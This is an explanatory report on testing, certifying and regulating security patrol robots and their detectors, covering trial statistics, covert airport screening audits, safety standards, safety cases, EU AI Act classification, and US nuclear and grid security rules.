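Buyers need to know how many trials a reported hit rate is based on. If a supplier stages 20 break-ins, a machine that misses one intruder in ten on average still has about a 12% chance of detecting all 20, and the supplier could then truthfully report a hit rate of 100%.

### How many trials a claim needs

If the trials are independent and the true hit rate is h, the chance of detecting every intruder in n trials is hⁿ. A result supports a claim at 95% confidence if a machine that fell short of the claim would have had at most a 5% chance of doing so well. To support a hit rate of at least 95% without any misses, n must be large enough that:

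0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The smallest number that works is 59. A claim of 99% needs 299 trials, and every miss adds to the total:

| Misses in the test | Trials needed to support 95% | Trials needed to support 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

If a system succeeds in all 20 trials, testers can be 95% confident only that its true hit rate is at least 86%. With 18 successes in 20, close to the score that Canh and colleagues reported for their simulated humanoid guard, that lower bound falls to 72%.

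These figures hold only if the tester fixes the number of trials in advance and counts them all. A machine that detects 90% of intruders has about a one-in-500 chance of detecting 59 in a row, but a supplier who restarts the count after every miss will eventually record such a run.

If an event does not occur in n trials, its true rate is probably below 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To support a claim that its false alarm rate is below one in 10,000, a detector would have to process about 30,000 harmless cases without an alarm. On a patrol, the tester can count time instead of cases, so three weeks without a false alarm would support a claim that the rate is below one a week.

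Injury records seem to provide little evidence of safety by this measure. Even if Knightscope's record before the Stanford accident was complete, its 35,000 hours could rule out only injury rates above one per 11,700 hours.

### Trials that resemble the site and the intruder

Ten break-ins by the same tester on the same dry night provide less evidence than ten on different nights, because the same conditions help or hinder the detector each time. A common correction divides the number of trials by:

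1 + (trials per night − 1) × correlation between trials on the same night

Suppose a site runs ten trials on each of six nights, and results from the same night have a correlation of 0.3. The 60 trials provide about as much evidence as 16 independent ones. Even with no misses, they support a hit rate of at least 83%, whereas 60 independent trials would support at least 95%.

The mix of trials matters too, because intruders choose their method. Suppose a detector catches everyone who walks and half of those who crawl. If one trial in ten involves crawling, the average detection rate is 95%, but an intruder who knows to crawl would be caught only half the time. Testers should report each method separately. Testing four methods 59 times each takes 236 trials, or about four and a half years at one a week. By then the supplier would probably have changed the software, and the early results might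 no longer apply.

A site can make testing manageable by accepting a weaker claim, since showing a 90% detection rate takes only 29 trials without a miss. It can also ask for the supplier's test-ground results and use its own trials to check whether they hold in the site's rain, lighting and clutter.

Testing the detector and the operator separately is easier than testing them together, but it can give a wrong estimate of their combined performance. Multiplying the two results assumes that the operator behaves the same way in a test as on a normal shift. An operator who knows that an exercise is under way will probably examine an alarm more carefully than one who has spent the night dismissing alarms set off by foxes.

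In an end-to-end test, a person poses as an intruder at a time the control room doesn't know, and the site passes only if guards reach the right place before the intruder could have done harm. Testers need to record the time of each step so that, if the site fails, they can tell whether the detector missed the intruder, the operator dismissed the alarm or the guards went to the wrong gate.

### Covert tests at American checkpoints

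American auditors have run tests like this at airports for years. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) Office of Inspector General (2019) told Congress that its 2015 tests had examined the body scanner, its recognition software and how well screeners found and resolved threats. According to figures leaked to ABC News in 2015, testers got banned items through in 67 of 70 attempts. Three detections in 70 are consistent with a true detection rate of about 1% to 12%, so bad luck can't explain the result.

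The inspector general testified that the TSA's internal tests had already shown similar failures, according to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*. The inspector general's office tested 20 airports in 2017. Fortune (2017) cited an unnamed ABC News source who put the failure rate "in the ballpark" of 80%, with faults in screeners' work, equipment and procedures. These leaked, historical figures can't show how well today's checkpoints perform.

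The TSA was slow to fix the weaknesses it found. In 2015 it set up a process to deal with vulnerabilities across the agency. GAO, Congress's audit office, reviewed the process and found that it had "not yet resolved any identified security vulnerabilities", as quoted in Defense Daily's *GAO Finds Mixed Results In TSA's Covert Testing Efforts*. The public version of GAO's report, published in 2019, left out the test results.

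The inspector general issued another classified report on 1 November 2025. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes undercover tests with simulated weapons and explosives that raised serious concerns about screening, but it gives no failure rate. Investigators also questioned whether the technology could detect threats in footwear well enough to support a 2025 policy that let passengers keep their shoes on.

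DHS allowed only 13 people to see one key finding, and the TSA's leaders were not among them. Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, testified that the department had carried out all the recommendations. But in a memo of 4 March 2026, the inspector general wrote that his office had received no evidence of this. Officials had also missed the 90-day deadline for stating whether they agreed with the findings. The recommendations were still "open and unresolved" that month.

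The secrecy kept the finding from the people who could have fixed the weakness. A site that runs covert tests on its robots can avoid this by deciding beforehand who will receive the results, who must act on them and by when.

### What the robot standards cover

A certificate can save a buyer some of this testing, but only for the hazards that the standard addresses. The standards most relevant to patrol robots mainly concern injury:

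| Standard | What it covers |
|---|---|
| ISO 13482 | Service robots and their physical contact with people |
| UL 3300 | Service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks |
| ANSI/RIA R15.08 | Industrial mobile robots |
| IEC 61508 | Electrical and electronic systems that carry out safety functions |

The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, so it is poorly suited to security robots. Its draft replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, also covers professional and commercial uses and adds information on functional safety, meaning the reliability of functions such as an emergency stop. ISO registered the final draft for formal approval in July 2025 and still listed it as awaiting approval in June 2026.

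The new edition excludes robots for industrial applications. A robot that patrols a shopping centre clearly fits its scope, but one that inspects pipes in a refinery at night may not. In 2025, ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, received its first major revision since 2011, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025). It was written with robot arms on production lines in mind, so it offers little help with mobile robots.

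UL 3300, from the American safety organisation UL, covers hazards such as fire, electric shock and collisions. The two mobile-robot standards suit warehouses and factories, where an employer can train staff and mark lanes. An ISO group has been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance, such as legged robots.

### Functional safety and machine learning

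IEC 61508 grades safety functions by how rarely they may fail dangerously. For a function in frequent or continuous use, safety integrity level 2 allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence from observation alone would take about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or 342 years for a single robot. The 2.5 million hours that Knightscope claims for its whole fleet would fall short, and the fleet has changed over that time.

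Engineers instead estimate the failure rate from data on individual parts, add backups and control the design process. This works well for relays, brakes and laser scanners, but badly for a neural network, which can fail to recognise a child in an unusual costume even when every component is working as designed.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, covers the functional safety of AI systems. It sorts uses of AI by their effect on safety, and AI technologies into three classes. Existing functional safety methods can handle the first class. The second needs additional measures, and no known measures are sufficient for the third. The report gives guidance rather than requirements, and ISO and IEC have been preparing a more detailed specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

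One practical solution is to keep the AI out of the final safeguard, as the STRANDS team did with its robots' bumper cut-off. The designer then has to prove that a simple circuit is reliable, which is much easier than proving that a neural network is.

None of this measures whether the robot catches intruders. A robot could be safe around people and still miss break-ins. Europe's EN 50131 standards for intruder alarms are more relevant because they grade systems by the skill and equipment of the intruder they should resist, but they assume fixed sensors. A site could use the grades to define its trials, but it would have to add requirements for how often the robot passes, how it handles a blocked route and what covers the site while the robot charges.

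### A safety case for a patrol robot

A safety case can cover both risks in one document. It is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. It breaks that main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Unlike a certificate, it has to address the specific site where the system will be used.

For a patrol robot, the main claim might be that the robot injures people no more often than a stated rate, and that the robot, its operators and the guards stop a stated share of intrusions. The supporting claims could look like this:

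| Claim | Evidence | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stops before it hits anyone | Braking tests on every surface, wet and dry | A stopping distance longer than the sensor's protective zone |
| A fault doesn't block an escape route | Forced stops at each doorway during fire drills | A door that people can't get past |
| The robot passes each protected point often enough | A month of logged passes | Gaps longer than an intrusion takes |
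| The detector recognises intruders | At least 59 staged intrusions for each method | More misses than the test plan allows |
| Guards arrive in time | Unannounced end-to-end tests | A late or misdirected response |
| One attack can't disable both safety and security | An independent attempt to hack the robot | Control of the stop circuit through the main software |
| The site stays protected during breakdowns | Outage records matched with guard rosters | An outage that nobody covered |

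Putting the claims together can expose a weak design before anyone buys the robot. In the storage-yard example, an hourly robot passes early enough for guards to arrive in about one intrusion in nine. If the detector catches 95% of the intruders it passes, and the operator accepts 80% of the real alarms, the chance of stopping an intruder is:

0.11 × 0.95 × 0.80 ≈ 8%

A site that needs to stop most intruders can't justify relying on this patrol, however good the detector's test results are. It would need fixed sensors, more robots or a stronger door.

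A combined safety and security case also shows where the two aims conflict, for example when a robot stops as a precaution and interrupts its patrol. If separate departments write the safety and security documents, each can approve its own without noticing that it undermines the other.

Critics of safety cases point out that the people who write them usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official review concluded that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed dangers they should have found, partly because they assumed that the Nimrod was already safe. The column on what would disprove each claim is a partial remedy. It works better if someone outside the project fills it in and has the authority to reject the case.

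### Which machines the EU treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act imposes its most detailed duties on systems it classes as high-risk. A system can fall into that class because it serves a purpose listed in the act's Annex III. It can also do so if it is one of certain regulated products, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party assessment.

In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties. European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) starts them on 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The stated reason is delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private data centre that buys robots in 2027 might therefore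 never have to meet the high-risk rules for that fleet.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the most detailed indication of whether patrol robots and automated checkpoints count as high-risk. EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July 2026 and that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The draft is not binding, but regulators are likely to follow its reasoning.

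| System | High-risk in the draft? |
|---|---|
| Robot on predefined patrols in a heating plant, for detection only | No |
| AI in cameras, radar or drone controls that protect an electricity site's perimeter | Yes |
| AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Yes |
| Border gate that compares a face with a passport | No |
| The same gate, if it also searches a criminal database | Yes |
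| Power-plant gate that compares a face with a list of authorised people | No |

The critical infrastructure category covers digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity. It applies only if a member state has formally identified the owner as a critical entity. It does not include airports and seaports, although they are critical infrastructure in the ordinary sense. It also excludes safety components in nuclear energy production, but could include AI in the electricity parts of a nuclear plant.

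The system must also be a safety component that directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity. The draft is hard to follow on this point. The Commission excludes the heating-plant robot because the robot can't intervene or prevent danger, but it includes perimeter cameras, which can't physically stop an intruder either. Elsewhere, the draft counts detecting dangerous situations as a safety function but excludes components designed solely to prevent damage by third parties. An intruder is a third party in the everyday sense, so that exclusion seems to cover perimeter protection too.

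A company selling a patrol robot to an electricity substation could use the draft to argue either that the robot is high-risk or that it isn't. If the robot is meant to detect intruders, the perimeter example is the closer match, and planning for high-risk status would be prudent until the Commission publishes the final text.

The July changes may give suppliers more room to argue that their robots are not high-risk. The new regulation's explanatory text ties a safety function to the provider's intended purpose, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the revised definition of a safety component as narrower. The European Commission looks for that purpose in instructions, technical documents and advertising. A supplier that sells the same robot as a convenient inspection aid rather than as protection against intruders may therefore be more likely to avoid the high-risk class. The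 Commission's product guidance also treats a component as safety-related if its failure endangers people, and counts a missed detection as a failure, but the Commission based that guidance on the older definition. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* says the narrower provisions take effect on 2 August 2028.

The European Commission writes that human involvement has no effect on whether a system's purpose is on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so a provider can't change a system's classification by promising that a human will make the decision. A provider may claim an exemption for a system that does narrow procedural or preparatory work, but it must document its reasons and register the system. A system that profiles people can't qualify.

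### Faces at gates and on patrol

The classification of a biometric system depends largely on whether people actively take part in the identification. They do when they stand in front of a power-plant gate, even if the gate searches a whole list of authorised staff, but not when they walk under a ceiling camera. A patrol robot that compares the faces of everyone it passes with a staff database would probably count as remote biometric identification and therefore as high-risk.

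A robot that only detects a person, or follows someone by the colour of their jacket, falls outside this category because it doesn't use biometric data to identify them. Detection is treated differently in border patrols, where the Commission would class a thermal camera system as high-risk if it looks for people crossing a border at an unauthorised place.

The draft's examples on watchlists appear to conflict. It treats a passport gate that also searches a criminal database as remote identification, but it does not treat a checkpoint where people knowingly face a scanner that searches a terrorism watchlist the same way. Travellers at a passport gate also knowingly face the camera. They may not know about the criminal database search, which could explain the difference, but the Commission does not say so.

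The AI Act generally bans real-time remote identification for law enforcement in publicly accessible places, with exceptions such as preventing a terrorist attack. An EU police force could use a vehicle like Dubai's DPR2 to search streets for the faces of wanted people only if the search fell under one of those exceptions.

Baggage software is outside the AI Act's biometric and critical infrastructure categories, because recognising a knife in a bag doesn't involve biometric data and the critical infrastructure category doesn't include airports. Instead, the EU must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new technical rules for aviation security equipment. Until it does, the existing aviation rule determines whether a screener must view an image that APID software has cleared.

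### What human oversight requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

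These duties answer some of Green's criticism of oversight policies, because a person with no training or no authority would not satisfy them. But the articles set no limit on the number of robots per operator and no minimum time for assessing an alarm. A buyer could assign 20 robots to one person even if the supplier provided a clear screen and a working stop button. The articles also do not explain how a person can oversee the system when it misses an intruder.

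Remote biometric identification has a stricter rule. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum work. The rule needn't double the workload, because the second person need only check the matches that the first accepts. It will remove fewer mistakes than it would if the reviewers' errors were independent, since both may wrongly accept a face that strongly resembles a wanted person's.

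### Patrol robots as machinery

A patrol robot is also a machine, and the EU's Machinery Regulation will apply to new machines from 20 January 2027. It replaces a 2006 directive and adds requirements for autonomous mobile machinery, including protection against hacking that could create a danger. It also requires third-party assessment of certain safety components that use machine learning and change their own behaviour.

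The regulation also requires autonomous mobile machinery, where relevant, to have a supervisory function that alerts a person to danger and lets them stop the machine remotely or move it to a safe position. The machine must not operate while that function is inactive. On a strict reading, a robot would have to stop whenever it lost its radio link. This protects bystanders, but an intruder with a jammer could easily halt the patrol. A second radio link and an alarm for every such stop would reduce the problem.

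The July 2026 changes moved machinery to a different part of the AI Act. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that only certain provisions of the act now apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write the high-risk requirements into the Machinery Regulation, in rules that apply by 2 August 2028. From January 2027 until those rules apply, a new robot will have to meet the general machinery requirements without these AI-specific additions. The move doesn't cancel the Annex III categories, so a robot that identifies people remotely could still be high-risk from December 2027.

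### American rules for nuclear and electricity sites

The United States has no equivalent general law, but its rules for some sites cover patrols and alarms in more detail than the EU's AI legislation does. Federal rules for nuclear power reactors require alarms and assessment video to appear at the same time in at least two continuously staffed alarm stations on site. A supplier's remote monitoring centre can provide extra monitoring but can't replace either required station.

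The same rules require armed security patrols to periodically check the barriers around protected and vital areas. An unarmed robot can't count as one of those patrols. The rules also require random patrols of accessible areas that contain equipment an attacker would need to sabotage. A robot might help with these patrols if the plant's security plan and the regulator allow it.

These requirements may change soon. A presidential order of May 2025 required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its reactor security rules and issue final rules within 18 months. An operator planning robot patrols at a plant should check which rules are in force before designing the patrols.

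The North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes mandatory standards for the electricity grid, which federal regulators approve. One of them, CIP-006, protects the areas that house important control computers. If a company detects unauthorised access through an entrance to certain of these areas, it must alert the responsible staff within 15 minutes. An alert could meet this rule and still arrive more than 13 minutes after the 90 seconds allowed in the earlier transformer example.

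Another standard, CIP-014, applies to transmission stations whose loss could cause widespread blackouts. Their owners must plan measures to deter, detect, delay, assess and respond to physical threats, and to communicate about them, and must have an independent party review the plan. The standard includes the right steps but doesn't set a patrol interval, hit rate or response time. An owner can use a robot but has to show how it fits into the plan.

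### Monitoring after deployment

Even a good trial goes out of date. Trees grow in front of cameras, staff change and suppliers update software. The site therefore needs its own record, with enough detail to recalculate the figures it relied on when it bought the system:

- each alarm, with its cause, the operator's decision and the time of every step
- each staged intrusion, including those that raised no alarm
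- each safety stop, collision, lost connection and hour without cover
- each change to the software, thresholds, route or number of robots per operator

Real intrusions are too rare to reveal a decline in detection quickly, so sites have to rely mainly on staged ones. Suppose a site stages ten a month and expects its detector to catch 95% of them. One miss in a month is unremarkable. A detector that still catches 95% will miss two or more in about 9% of months, so two misses justify an investigation. It will miss three or more in only about 1% of months, so after three misses the site could reasonably stop relying on the detector and send guards on patrol until it finds the cause.

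That rule would not catch every problem immediately. If the true hit rate fell to 70%, three or more misses would occur in about 62% of months, so the chance of noticing within two months would be about 85%. Tracking the trend over several months would help find smaller declines.

The site should suspend a robot without waiting for statistical evidence if it injures someone, fails to respond to a stop command or shows signs of an intruder in its software. The site should also suspend a robot if its logs are missing, because nobody can then tell whether it is working properly. If the cause might affect the whole fleet, as a software fault can, the site needs to stop the other robots too and cover their routes another way.

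The AI Act will make part of this compulsory for high-risk systems. Organisations that use them must monitor them and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to believe the system presents a risk, they must suspend use and tell the provider and the national market surveillance authority. A site that runs one large exercise a year could comply and still delete the logs from one exercise before the next.

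After a serious incident, the user must inform the provider immediately, and the provider must report to the authority. The provider generally has 15 days from becoming aware of the incident, but only ten days for a death and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. American employers must report an employee's work-related death to the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, within eight hours, and a work-related hospital admission within 24.

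If the Commission keeps its heating-plant example, many detection-only robots will fall outside the AI Act's monitoring duties, but the buyer can write similar duties into the contract. The supplier would have to announce software changes before installing them, hand over the logs on request and warn every customer when one robot in the fleet develops a dangerous fault. The site operator would report injuries, missed intruders and suspected hacking to the supplier, and tell its guards at once whenever the robot is out of service.
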